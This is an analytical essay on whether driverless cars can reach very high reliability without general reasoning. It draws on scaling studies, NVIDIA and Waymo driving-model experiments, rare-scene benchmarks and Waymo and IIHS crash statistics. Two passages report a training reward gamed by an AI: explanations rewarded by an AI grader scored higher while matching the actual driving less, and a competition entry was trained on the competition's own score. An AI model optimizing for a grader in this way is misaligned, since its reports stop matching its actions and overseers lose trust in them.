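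Rare cases could still matter if they did enough harm. The AI researcher Hector Levesque warns against engineering a system until it handles 99.9 percent of cases and then stopping, in *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (Nautilus, 2017), an extract from his book of the same name. He imagines a new technology that might solve a problem that kills 36,000 people a year, about the number who died on US roads in 2012. In simulations, the technology usually kills fewer than 100 people a year. But one run in a thousand gives a million deaths, one in a million gives 10 billion, and one in a billion gives 100 trillion, which he admits is impossible and uses only for the arithmetic.

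Each kind of disaster is 1,000 times rarer than the one before but 10,000 times as deadly, so it adds ten times as much to the average. After a billion runs, an analyst might have seen none of the worst disasters and would report an average of about 10,000 deaths a year, well below 36,000, when the true average is 100,000. More testing on ordinary cases would have made the analyst more confident in the estimate without making it more accurate.

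Car crashes can't follow this pattern, because a single crash can kill only the people in or near the vehicles. Crashes that are 1,000 times rarer can't be 10,000 times as deadly. The total harm from rare cases in driving therefore depends mainly on how often they happen, which the four-step argument leaves out. The exception is a failure that affects a whole fleet at once, since the cars may all run the same software and depend on the same network. Marcus mentions ten cars that stalled in the middle of a busy street when they lost contact with their control centre.

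### The comparison with human mistakes

Online debates about driverless cars have focused on this gap. *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* (kraemahz, 2022), a LessWrong post, lists sinkholes, landslides and eroded road edges, along with things people might do to a driverless car, such as boxing it in, throwing paint at its sensors, or posing as road workers to rob it. kraemahz ends by asking whether a car that drives better than people in normal traffic could make up for being worse than them in such extreme situations.

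Those who think a car could be reliable without general intelligence might point out that human drivers set a low standard, since people drive drunk, tired and distracted. Situations in which only general intelligence can prevent a crash may be rarer, per mile, than crashes caused by these lapses. If so, a car could fail in every one of those situations and still be safer than the average driver.

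All four steps of the argument can hold whether situations that need general reasoning cause many fatal crashes or few. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such situations arise once every 10,000 miles, that the car mishandles half of them, and that one mishandled case in 1,000 kills someone. The car then has a fatal crash from this cause every 20 million miles, over four times as often as human drivers have one from all causes. If only one mishandled case in 10,000 is fatal, it has one every 200 million miles, less than half the human rate.

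Commenters on the post added that people don't handle the listed cases well either. One, quanticle, asked what you would do if someone stood in front of your car to delay you. He thought cars should be designed to follow the rules people actually follow, not only the written ones. That would have got a car out of Brooks's T-junction, if the car had known which rules people break and when. Another, ChristianKl, said a car only has to make the kinds of decisions people make in a few seconds, which leaves out much of what a general intelligence can do.

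The usual answer is that rare situations occur often enough to matter even at human levels of safety. A good record on motorways proves little, because motorways are the easy part of driving. The average driver is also the wrong standard if the car replaces a careful, sober one. Most of the value of a driverless car comes from removing the driver, so a system that handles only the easy cases lacks most of that value, however safe it is.

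Hard cases may also become more frequent once driverless cars are common. Viliam, another commenter, expected new crimes, such as robbers blocking a road because they can count on a driverless car to stop, while a human driver might run them over. A trick that works on one car will work on every car with the same software, so people have a reason to repeat it. Nobody can tell from past mileage how often this will happen. But a popular trick soon stops being rare, which makes it easier to find and fix.

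Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have in the same areas, so the evidence on injuries now favours those who stress human mistakes. But Waymo chooses where its cars drive and has people available to help them, so its record doesn't show what would happen if they drove everywhere without help.

### Measuring how much help a machine needs

The yes-or-no label "AI-complete" doesn't distinguish a car that needs human help once a day from one that needs it every minute, since neither is fully independent. Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, proposed a way to measure the difference. They took the Turing machine, the idealized computer used in complexity theory, and added a human it can send questions to. Theorists call such a helper an oracle, meaning that the machine can use its answers without any account of how it found them. A problem's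 difficulty then depends on how much of the work the machine can do and how much it has to pass to the human.

In the simplest version of the model Yampolskiy describes, the human always answers certain kinds of question correctly, and every answer takes the same time. In other versions, the time grows with the length of the question, the answer is correct only with some probability, or people do better work when they are paid. All three refinements matter for a robotaxi with remote assistance.

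A hypothetical car that averages 20 miles an hour and asks a person for help once every 100 miles would ask once every five hours. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the person works for about one six-hundredth of the driving time. A better car that asks once every 10,000 miles needs a hundredth as much help. Both cars face the same problem, which may well be AI-complete, but one operator could in principle support a hundred times as many of the better cars.

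The accuracy of the operator's answers limits the reliability of the system. If the operator is wrong once in 100 answers, the car that asks every 100 miles gets a wrong answer every 10,000 miles. If the car always acts on the answers and every wrong one leads to a failure, it can't do better than four nines per mile, however well it drives the rest of the time. The answers must also arrive in time, since one that takes 30 seconds is useless to a car that has two seconds to brake.

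However, a car can ask for help less often because it is overconfident rather than more competent. If it mistakes the worker's held sign for a fixed one, for example, it won't ask for help. Forecasters therefore need to track failures as well as requests for help. The general-reasoning view implies that at least one of these numbers will stop falling, while the engineering view implies that both can keep falling together.

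### A test that seemed to need common sense

People have been wrong about which tasks need general intelligence, and the Winograd schemas are a well-documented case. Levesque proposed them in 2010 as a test of machine understanding. In a typical question, the reader sees "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and must say what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. People answer at once because they know how objects fit into containers.

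The test's designers tried to rule out shortcuts. Changing a single word reverses the answer, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one version right and the other wrong, and scores 50 percent on average. They also excluded sentences that a program could solve by counting which words tend to appear together. A sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because it is going "so fast" would be excluded, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

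Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe the later results in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*, a 2023 paper, dates the first better-than-chance result to 2018, at 57.1 percent. Kocijan's system reached 72.5 percent in May 2019, and another reached 90.1 percent that November. Both were language models trained first on large amounts of general text and then on problems of this kind.

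Kocijan and colleagues, who include Marcus and two of the test's designers, concluded that solving the schemas is no substitute for common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in a February 2011 email, warning that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques for one narrow kind of sentence but no progress on understanding.

Engineers can take encouragement from this, because experts judged that a task required common sense, and nine years later machines did it by what several of those experts regard as other means. Their intuitions about police gestures and blocked streets may be no better. An earlier definition of hard AI problems shows how closely such labels depend on opinion. Yampolskiy reports that in 2003 von Ahn and colleagues counted a problem as hard if no current program could solve it and the AI community agreed that a solution was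 hard to find, so a problem stops being hard under this definition once someone writes a program that solves it.

The schemas are much weaker evidence about high reliability. A score of 90.1 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences means 27 wrong answers, on questions that people should get almost entirely right. Driving requires far higher reliability than that, and shortcuts that work for nine sentences in ten might be useless for the tenth. Even a perfect score could not distinguish a system that is right 99.9 percent of the time from one that is right 99.99 percent of the time, because both would usually get all 273 questions right.

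Mitchell describes what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, in which people see a machine do something impressive and assume that it has moved along a continuous path towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Someone who expects the last nines of reliability to come from the same methods as the first may be making this mistake. But the comparison holds only if the last nines differ in kind from the first, and the two sides disagree about that.

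### When a general model helps to drive

Both sides can also claim the Winograd result because the winning systems were fairly general, having learned from text about almost everything rather than from a list of schemas alone. A car that uses a vision-language model raises the same question about which side its success would support. Such a model is a general AI model, trained on images and text, that can describe a scene and reason about it in words.

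Suppose such a model recognizes that a worker is holding the stop sign, infers that the worker is controlling traffic, and has the car wait. If this makes the car reliable, engineers will say the added component worked, and supporters of the general-reasoning view will say that component is the general reasoning they had called necessary. We then can't decide which side was right by asking whether the car became reliable "without general intelligence".

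Engineers could also use the model before the car leaves the factory, to find rare scenes in recordings, label them, or invent new scenes for a simulator. They could then train a much smaller network to do the driving. That network would contain no general reasoner, but engineers would have needed one to build it this way. Whether this counts as a success for engineering is largely a matter of definition.

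The claim that a car must reason about unfamiliar scenes while it drives is different from the claim that somebody must use general AI to build the car. Both are much weaker than the claim that reliable self-driving cars will be impossible until there is artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do nearly any job a person can. A vision-language model could reason well enough about streets and still be unable to run a company or look after a child. In that case, reliable cars could arrive well before artificial general intelligence, even if rare cases need general reasoning.

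Engineers can test the claim about reasoning while driving by removing the general model from a car, or replacing it with a narrow system trained on the same driving data, and measuring how much the failure rate rises. The general-reasoning view predicts that most of the increase will come in unfamiliar situations. If the narrow system handles those situations just as well, the general model's success in them did not depend on its breadth.

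### Slow improvement and no improvement

The most obvious test of the two views, plotting failures against data to see whether the curve levels off, works badly if improvement is slow. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, ten times as much data cuts the failure rate by only about 21 percent (10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79), and halving it takes 1,024 times as much data. An engineer who watched a fleet improve at this rate for years could easily conclude that it had stopped improving.

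Two hypothetical fleets both start at 100 failures per million miles, or four nines of reliability per mile. The first follows a pure power law with exponent 0.1, so its failure rate can get arbitrarily close to zero. The second can never get below 40 failures per million miles, but the other 60 shrink faster, with an exponent of 0.18.

| Data, compared with the start | Failures per million miles, no floor | Failures per million miles, floor of 40 |
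|---|---|---|
| Same | 100 | 100 |
| 10 times | 79 | 80 |
| 100 times | 63 | 66 |
| 1,000 times | 50 | 57 |
| 1 million times | 25 | 45 |

With a hundred times the data, the two fleets still differ by only about 5 percent. Engineers would have to count roughly 1,700 failures to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would need less than two months if it failed about 63 times per million miles, but more than 700 years if the failures were fatal crashes at the human rate. Even these figures assume that the engineers already know both curves, but in practice they would have to estimate them from the same data.

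Changes in where and when a fleet drives can also hide whether its cars are improving. If a company keeps expanding into harder cities, its reported failure rate may stay flat even though its cars are getting better on every street where they already drove. The rate can also fall without any improvement in the cars if the company withdraws from difficult roads. A comparison over time is therefore informative only if it covers the same roads, hours and weather.

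A real floor would not prove that general reasoning is necessary either. If new vehicles, signs and habits keep appearing, a car that learns only from experience will always be somewhat behind, even if it can learn each new thing from a single example. Faster updates would then lower the floor without making the car any more general. Even without a floor, if the exponent is as low as 0.1, driving data alone would practically never make cars reliable, because the next nine requires ten billion times as much data.

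### Predictions beyond 99.99 percent

Other measurements distinguish the views better than the failure curve does. One is how much fixing one failure helps a machine handle other situations, for instance whether a car that has learned to handle a flooded underpass can also handle a burst water main and a road covered in spilled milk.

New cities are another useful test, because a move exposes the cars to many unfamiliar situations at once. The engineering view allows for some trouble at first but implies that each new city should take less work than the last. The general-reasoning view is that every city has local customs that a car can't infer from the ones it has learned elsewhere. Koopman's stop-or-ask view predicts that requests for help and safe stops will rise sharply on arrival while crashes stay rare.

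Few people on any side have given numbers, so the predictions in the table are inferences from their arguments, not forecasts they have made. They apply to reliability of at least 99.99 percent per mile, within a fixed operating domain except where a row concerns new cities. A company's results could match the engineering column on crashes and the general-reasoning column on help. In that case, the argument that rare cases need general reasoning would hold for finishing trips but not for safety.

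| What to measure | Engineering view | General-reasoning view | Stop-or-ask view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures as data grows | Keep falling, with no floor high enough to matter | Level off until the car can reason generally | Dangerous failures depend more on how well the car detects unfamiliar situations than on data |
| New failure classes | Become steadily scarcer | Keep appearing at a high rate | Keep appearing, but the car notices most of them in time |
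| Whether fixes carry over | One fix covers a whole class and often its neighbours | A fix covers little beyond the case that prompted it | Matters less, because people handle what the fixes miss |
| Help needed per mile | Falls towards zero | Stops falling, or falls only as failures rise | Falls slowly and stays above zero, at a bearable cost |
| Performance in new cities | Each city takes less work than the last | Failures jump in each city, and local data has to bring them down | Requests and safe stops jump, while crashes stay rare |
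| Adding a general model | Helps about as much as other good sources of data | Brings a large gain, mostly in unfamiliar situations | Helps if it improves the alarm or answers questions in place of people |

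## Experiments: more data against general reasoning

A direct test of the two views would compare how often two cars fail in rare situations when they differ in only one respect, such as the amount of driving data or whether they use a general model. This would require far too many miles on public roads, so researchers use recordings and simulators, where they can change one factor and rerun the same scenes.

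In an open-loop test, a model watches the start of a recorded scene and plans a path, and a program compares that path with the one the human driver took. The model's plan has no effect on the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model steers a car in a simulator, so a small mistake changes what it sees next and can grow into a crash. Open-loop tests are cheaper to run, but models that do well in them have often not done well in closed-loop tests.

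### More driving data

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) measured how driving models improve with more data and computing power. The team had 447,000 hours of recorded driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, and trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Each model received five seconds of a scene, reduced to road lines, traffic lights and the positions of road users, and had to predict how eight of those road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

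The loss fell as a power of the computing budget, much as it does in language models. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.63 and the best number of training examples as compute to the power 0.44, so with ten times the compute, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. Unlike the scaling exponent, these two exponents describe only how to divide a computing budget, so they can't be used to estimate how much compute another nine of reliability would take.

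For the same amount of training compute, the best driving model had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model, and it needed much more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most of the recordings show driving straight ahead, so a model needs many recordings to learn the less common manoeuvres.

The curve also began to flatten, and a power law plus a constant fitted it better than a power law alone. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can be certain whether the driver ahead will turn left or right. The researchers think the flattening more likely came from the limited data, the overlap between examples and the simplified picture of each scene. Loss is also different from failure rate, so a floor in the loss does not necessarily mean a floor in the failure rate.

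For a closed-loop test, the researchers adapted the models to drive a simulated car along a route for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements and others reacted to the car. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. As the computing budget grew, failures fell along a curve like the one for loss. This is good evidence for the engineering view, but the failure count combines collisions with hesitation, so we can't tell from it which of the two improved. The largest budget was only a few hundred times the smallest, and the researchers don't claim to have established a power law for failures.

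The study reports no separate results for rare situations, so it remains unclear whether they improved as fast as ordinary ones. It does have separate curves for the test car, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Their slopes differ, so even common road users become more predictable at different rates. The average error can also fall while the error in rare scenes rises. Suppose that rare scenes make up 0.03 percent of driving and that a model starts with the same error in all scenes. If a change doubled the error in the rare scenes and cut it by 1 percent everywhere else, the average would still fall by 0.97 percent.

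The data set is also small relative to how rarely tail situations occur. A situation that arises on average once in 10 million miles has a 57 percent chance of being absent from a random 5.6 million miles.

Choosing which data to train on can matter as much as adding more. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who trained on 30,000 hours of driving sorted into 23 kinds of scenario and got significant gains by raising the share of long-tail scenarios. Waymo's models also learned as much about driving the car from ten miles of watching other vehicles as from two to three miles of human demonstration, so a fleet on busy streets collects more useful experience than its own mileage suggests. The watched vehicles were all near Waymo's own cars, though, so recordings from elsewhere might be less useful.

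*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA about a driving model that writes out its reasons, reports a smaller test. NVIDIA trained a version with half a billion parameters on between 100,000 and 2 million video clips. In this open-loop test, the model proposed six paths for the next six seconds, and the error was the average distance between the human driver's path and the nearest of the six. Going from 100,000 clips to 2 million cut the error by 14 percent, from 1.016 to 0.874 metres, but the last 1.5 million clips cut it by only 0.7 percent. The test may understate the value of data, because the model was small and NVIDIA kept the number of training steps fixed. It also covered driving in general, not hard scenes.

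### How often a model has seen something

Rare cases are easier to study in image models, because researchers can count how often each concept appears in the training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) did this for about 4,000 concepts, five training sets and 34 models. Each tenfold increase in the number of examples of a concept raised accuracy on it by roughly the same number of percentage points. The models also did badly on a new test set of rare concepts. These results count against the hope that broad training on web images would by itself teach a model about things it had hardly seen.

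The finding is now mainly of historical interest because it concerned image generators and models such as CLIP, which match pictures with captions and cannot reason through an unfamiliar scene in words. Accuracy also can't exceed 100 percent, so the straight line must eventually bend, and it doesn't show how much more data it would take to go from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) later tested CLIP models on pairs of objects that never occurred together in training, and found that they could predict accuracy from how often each object had occurred individually. The models had evidently learned the objects separately and could combine them in new ways. However, Qu and Xie (2025) found that accuracy on a common object dropped when it appeared beside something it seldom accompanies. Such a model could probably pick out everything in Koopman's picture of the worker holding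 a stop sign, but it wouldn't necessarily know what the worker wants.

### Writing out reasons before steering

NVIDIA's Alpamayo is an attempt to supply that understanding. It takes video from two front cameras, writes a sentence or two about what it will do and why (for instance, that it is slowing for a stop sign and yielding to a black SUV), and plans a path for the next six seconds. Its overall data set holds 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. For the reasoning, NVIDIA used 700,000 clips with explanations written by people and other AI models.

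To measure what the explanations add, NVIDIA trained the same starting model on the same clips in three ways. One version only planned a path, one first named the manoeuvre, such as braking or steering left, and one first wrote the full explanation. The figures below use the same distance error as before and are for models with half a billion parameters that also received the planned route.

| What the model produces | Error in ordinary scenes | Error in hard scenes |
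|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Manoeuvre, then path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Explanation, then path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Explanations cut the error by almost 13 percent in hard scenes and by about 5 percent in ordinary ones. The general-reasoning view predicts a larger gain in hard scenes, but about half of the gain there came from naming the manoeuvre without giving any reason for it. The explanations also add information during training. A clip labelled "yielding to the black SUV" shows the network which part of the picture mattered, and this could improve its driving even if the reasoning it writes on the road has no effect.

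All three versions were also built on the same pretrained language model, so the comparison shows the value of writing reasons down but not how much worse a car would drive without the general model.

The closed-loop test used 75 difficult 20-second scenes. Other road users followed their recorded paths, so they could not react to the car. The model with explanations left the road in 11 percent of scenes, compared with 17 percent for the path-only model, and came too close to another road user in 3 percent, compared with 4 percent. The paper describes these as reductions of 35 and 25 percent. But the second reduction amounts to about one scene, and it is smaller than the margins of error, which are two or three percentage points on each figure. The two models performed nearly the same on a score that counts close encounters only when the car was to blame, with 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres between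 events. NVIDIA also excluded any event in which the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, because the simulator's images become unreliable there. This may have removed some of the worst failures.

An ordinary engineering change improved the at-fault score much more. When NVIDIA replaced the component that produced the path piece by piece with one that generates a smooth path directly, the distance between at-fault events rose from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres.

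Further training showed that a model's explanations can improve without its driving improving. NVIDIA rewarded the model for explanations that another AI model graded highly, and the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the share of cases in which the driving matched the explanation fell from 62 to 53 percent, and the planned path moved slightly further from the human one. A second reward, for doing what the explanation said, raised the match to 85 percent. The rate of close encounters fell only from 6.9 to 6.2 percent with both rewards, then to 3.7 percent once NVIDIA added a penalty for unsafe paths, so most of the safety gain came from the penalty.

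If the written reasons guide the car, changing them should change its path. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes a test of this on Alpamayo that replaces the model's explanation with another text and leaves the camera images unchanged. Reinserting the model's own explanation by the same method produced exactly the same path, so the replacement procedure does not itself alter the path. If the model drove the same way whatever the text said, its explanations would not be guiding its driving.

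Reasoning also takes time. The path-only model took 29 milliseconds per decision, and the one with explanations took 99, just under the 100 that NVIDIA treats as the limit for driving. NVIDIA put the model in a test car, which drove through city streets without human intervention, but the paper doesn't report how far.

### Human ratings of rare scenes

A model's distance from the recorded path is a poor measure of how well it handles strange situations, because there is often more than one good response. Waymo released a data set that uses human judgments instead. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 4,021 clips, about 12 hours in all, of construction zones, animals, debris, cyclists losing control and similar hazards. To see how rare such scenes are, the team searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs with rules and a general AI model, which picked out 0.1 percent of the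 miles. Human reviewers narrowed that to 0.03 percent, or roughly one mile in 3,300.

Trained raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, taking off points for danger, broken rules, slow reactions, needless braking and wasted time. If a model's path closely follows a rated path, it receives that path's score. The score falls as the model's path departs from all three, to a minimum of 4. The test is open loop. Xu and colleagues at Waymo report results for six models that outside teams entered in a public competition.

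| Model | Writes out its reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |

Poutine's win may not be due to reasoning, because its makers also used the competition's own score as a reward in training. Among the other five entries, models that reason in words show no advantage. These entries also differ in training data and design, so the competition is not a controlled experiment. Xu and colleagues noticed that extra data from other sources helped the reasoning models more than the two diffusion models, DiffusionLTF and UniPlan. They suggest that reasoning helps a model apply what it learned from one data set to another, but this is based on very few entries.

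Waymo's own experiment was better controlled. It started from a version of Google's Gemini that scored 7.14 on a separate set of rare scenes. Training on the roughly 2,000 new clips of rare situations raised the score to 7.22. Adding more cameras raised it by the same amount, to 7.30, and having the model propose several paths brought it to 7.39.

The ratings also cast doubt on the distance errors in NVIDIA's and Waymo's other studies, because distance error and human ratings agreed only loosely across 19 entries. One model had among the smallest distance errors and one of the worst ratings, and HMVLM had the opposite. The ratings are limited too. Their minimum is 4, so a path that hits a pedestrian scores much the same as one that is merely far from anything the raters considered, and an average near 8 doesn't show how many scenes ended badly.

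### Answers without the picture

A general model can help in a rare scene only if it uses the image of that scene. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) used DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about 19,200 driving images, to test whether models do this. They put the questions to 12 vision-language models with clean images, with images degraded in 15 ways (for example by fog, darkness or a failed camera), and with no image. The models only answered questions, so neither kind of driving test applies.

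The models scored about as well without any image as with clean ones. They gave plausible answers based on general knowledge and hints in the questions, and the scoring methods, including grades from another AI model, often didn't detect this. Existing test data made guessing easy. In the dataset that Xie and colleagues started from, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6 percent of the questions about what the car would do next. They balanced the answers for DriveBench, but the problem persisted.

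This is a serious weakness for driving, because general knowledge describes what usually happens, and tail cases such as the held stop sign are exceptions.

DriveBench also bears on the stop-or-ask view, because the models showed some ability to recognize a damaged image but mentioned the damage only when asked about it directly. A car that relied on such a model to report damaged images would need to keep asking it about them. The results date from January 2025 and the examples of failures come from GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 make things up. They are still a good reason to test any driving model with the cameras covered before trusting its score.

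### Using a general model to find the failures

A general model may be more useful to engineers outside the car, where it can run for hours and check its guesses. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that ordinary driving drowns out what a network could learn from rare events, so they propose finding the failures first and then training on them. Their method, scenario boosting, adapts boosting, an older technique in which a program collects the examples a model gets wrong, gives them more weight and trains again. The older technique works badly on driving data because a single mislabelled recording can dominate the training. It is also limited to the existing recordings.

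Scenario boosting therefore works with named situations, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic. If s is a situation and G(s) is a source of many variations of it, the aim is to find the model settings θ that achieve

the minimum over θ of the maximum over s of the average loss on G(s)

Training is meant to improve the model's average performance in whichever situation it handles worst. A single bad label now does little harm, because it barely changes an average over many variations.

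Suppose one model fails only when a fallen motorcyclist lies in the road, which happens in one scene in a million, but it fails every time. Another fails at random in one scene in 100,000. Ordinary training minimizes average error, so it favors the first model, which fails a tenth as often. Scenario boosting favors the second, because its failure rate in its worst situation is 0.001 percent rather than 100 percent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also want a low average, but they consider it unacceptable for a model to always fail in some situation, however rare.

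Meteor, Mobileye's agent built around a vision-language model, carries out the search. In one example, it examined people a detector had missed and guessed that the detector needed a visible head, torso and legs. It then searched an index of millions of hours of driving with queries it wrote, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the detector does much worse than average on the matches, Meteor accepts the guess and sends the matches for retraining. If there are too few matches, it can generate realistic videos and vary them, turning day to night or adding snow.

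The example shows how one repair might cover many scenes that look unrelated, from a person behind a barrier to one in a long coat. If most failures group together like this, there could be few enough classes to fix one by one. The two posts from May 2026 include pictures of such classes but report no failure rates, before or after retraining. They also don't report how many classes Meteor has found or whether new ones are becoming rare. Mobileye could settle much of this by publishing the share of failures that belong to a class seen only once.

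Meteor's search also has gaps. It starts from failures in the training data, so it can't start from a situation that no Mobileye car has recorded. The maximum covers only situations that the agent can name and doesn't account for how common they are. Meteor would therefore prioritise an aeroplane on the road, one of Mobileye's examples, over a child behind a parked van if the model handled the aeroplane slightly worse.

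Generated scenes can fill some of the first gap. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a system that generates interactive worlds. The Waymo model produces camera and lidar data for scenes that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the street. Genie 3 learned from a much wider range of video than driving logs, so it can generate an elephant that looks and moves roughly like a real one. But someone still has to think of a rare event to test for it. Passing such a test is also only as reassuring as the scene is realistic, and realism is hardest to check for the events with the fewest real recordings.

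### From percentages to nines

A fall from 17 to 11 percent is a gain of log10(17/11), or 0.19 of a nine. The table puts NVIDIA's results on this scale. The last two rows are distance errors, so treating them as failure rates gives only a rough comparison.

| Change | Result | Part of a nine |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, leaving the road | 17% to 11% of scenes | 0.19 |
| Explanations, close encounters | 4% to 3% of scenes | 0.12 |
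| All three training rewards, close encounters | 6.9% to 3.7% | 0.27 |
| Explanations, distance error in hard scenes | 0.994 m to 0.868 m | 0.06 |
| Twenty times as many clips, distance error | 1.016 m to 0.874 m | 0.07 |

Five or six successive improvements as large as the one in the first row would add one nine of reliability. A car that stays on the road in 89 percent of hard scenes would need three more nines to reach 99.99 percent. Neither data nor reasoning has come close to that in a published experiment of this kind, and the gains are too small and uncertain to show which would reach it first.

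The tests couldn't confirm such reliability anyway. If a car gets through n independent scenes without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing 99.99 percent reliability per scene takes about 30,000 scenes without a failure. NVIDIA's 75 scenes could show 96 percent at best. NVIDIA's *What are the best tools for testing autonomous vehicle behavior*, a promotional page from May 2026, reports roughly 900 reconstructed scenes available for the company's simulator, enough to show 99.7 percent. Waymo's 1,505 test clips could show 99.8 percent, and even DriveBench's 20,498 questions are too few to show 99.99 percent.

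Testing only on hard scenes partly gets around this. If hard scenes make up one mile in 3,300 and all failures happen in them, a car that fails once in every three hard miles already has four nines per mile overall, and a few dozen hard miles would be enough to check. Human drivers have one police-reported crash per 533,000 miles. To match them, a car could crash at most once in about 160 hard miles, and showing this would take about 480 hard miles without a crash. Showing that it matches them on fatal crashes would take more than 80,000 hard miles without one. Waymo's 12 hours of clips would cover 240 miles at 20 miles an hour.

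The shortcut works only if the hard scenes are a fair sample of everything that could go wrong, but people and programs picked these clips partly because they looked interesting. Waymo estimated how rare such scenes are from 6.4 million miles of logs. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles would most likely not appear in those logs.

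## Crash records of driverless cars

Robotaxis have driven much further than any experiment could, in whatever traffic they met. US rules require robotaxi operators to report crashes but not mileage, and both are needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so most of the evidence concerns its cars.

### Waymo's count and the human benchmark

The latest figures, which Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, cover 271.3 million rider-only miles to the end of June. Waymo's cars drove about 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 55 more crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 357 more in which an airbag went off, and 841 more with any injury.

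If the 55 serious crashes avoided are 94.8 percent of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 58, and Waymo's cars had about 3.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Waymo's miles per crash | Reduction | Gain in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 90 million | 95% | 1.3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 3.4 million | 82% | 0.7 |
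| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 1.5 million | 82% | 0.7 |

Three crashes are few enough for luck to matter. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A fleet that averaged 0.62 serious crashes over this distance would have a 2.5 percent chance of three or more, and a fleet that averaged 8.8 would have a 2.5 percent chance of three or fewer. The 95 percent range is from one serious crash per 31 million miles to one per 440 million. Human drivers in the benchmark have one per 4.7 million miles, so even the highest crash rate in the range is 85 percent lower than theirs.

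Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars work, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Since crashes are more common in dense districts, it weights each part of a city by how much Waymo cars drive there. It also assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, which raises the human figure for any-injury crashes by about half. It doesn't adjust for unreported serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

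Waymo's crash data come from the reports it must file with NHTSA and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Both sides of the comparison count vehicles involved in crashes, which avoids the mismatch between fleet and national figures described earlier.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in three peer-reviewed papers. One sets out the benchmarks, and the other two apply them to 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles of driving. No journal has reviewed the results for 271 million miles, but anyone can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation.

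### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison using federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*, preprint). Because the reports include trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes involving all companies' self-driving cars, 159 met this standard, including doubtful cases. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human driver, over about 50 million miles.

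That is 68 percent fewer than human drivers had per mile, with a 95 percent range of 60 to 75 percent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The rate of all crashes was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes.

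The two studies give very different injury crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives most weight to the busy districts where its cars drive, whereas IIHS counts only police reports and covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars probably have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on either benchmark, but the size of the difference depends on which is used. Even by Waymo's own broad count, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 55 percent below the IIHS figure of 1.49 for human drivers across all four cities.

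### Whether the rate is still falling

Drive/fail/fix implies that a fleet's failures per mile should fall as its experience grows. Waymo's last three releases show at most a slight improvement.

| Data to | Rider-only miles | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 94% | 82% | 82% |
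| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

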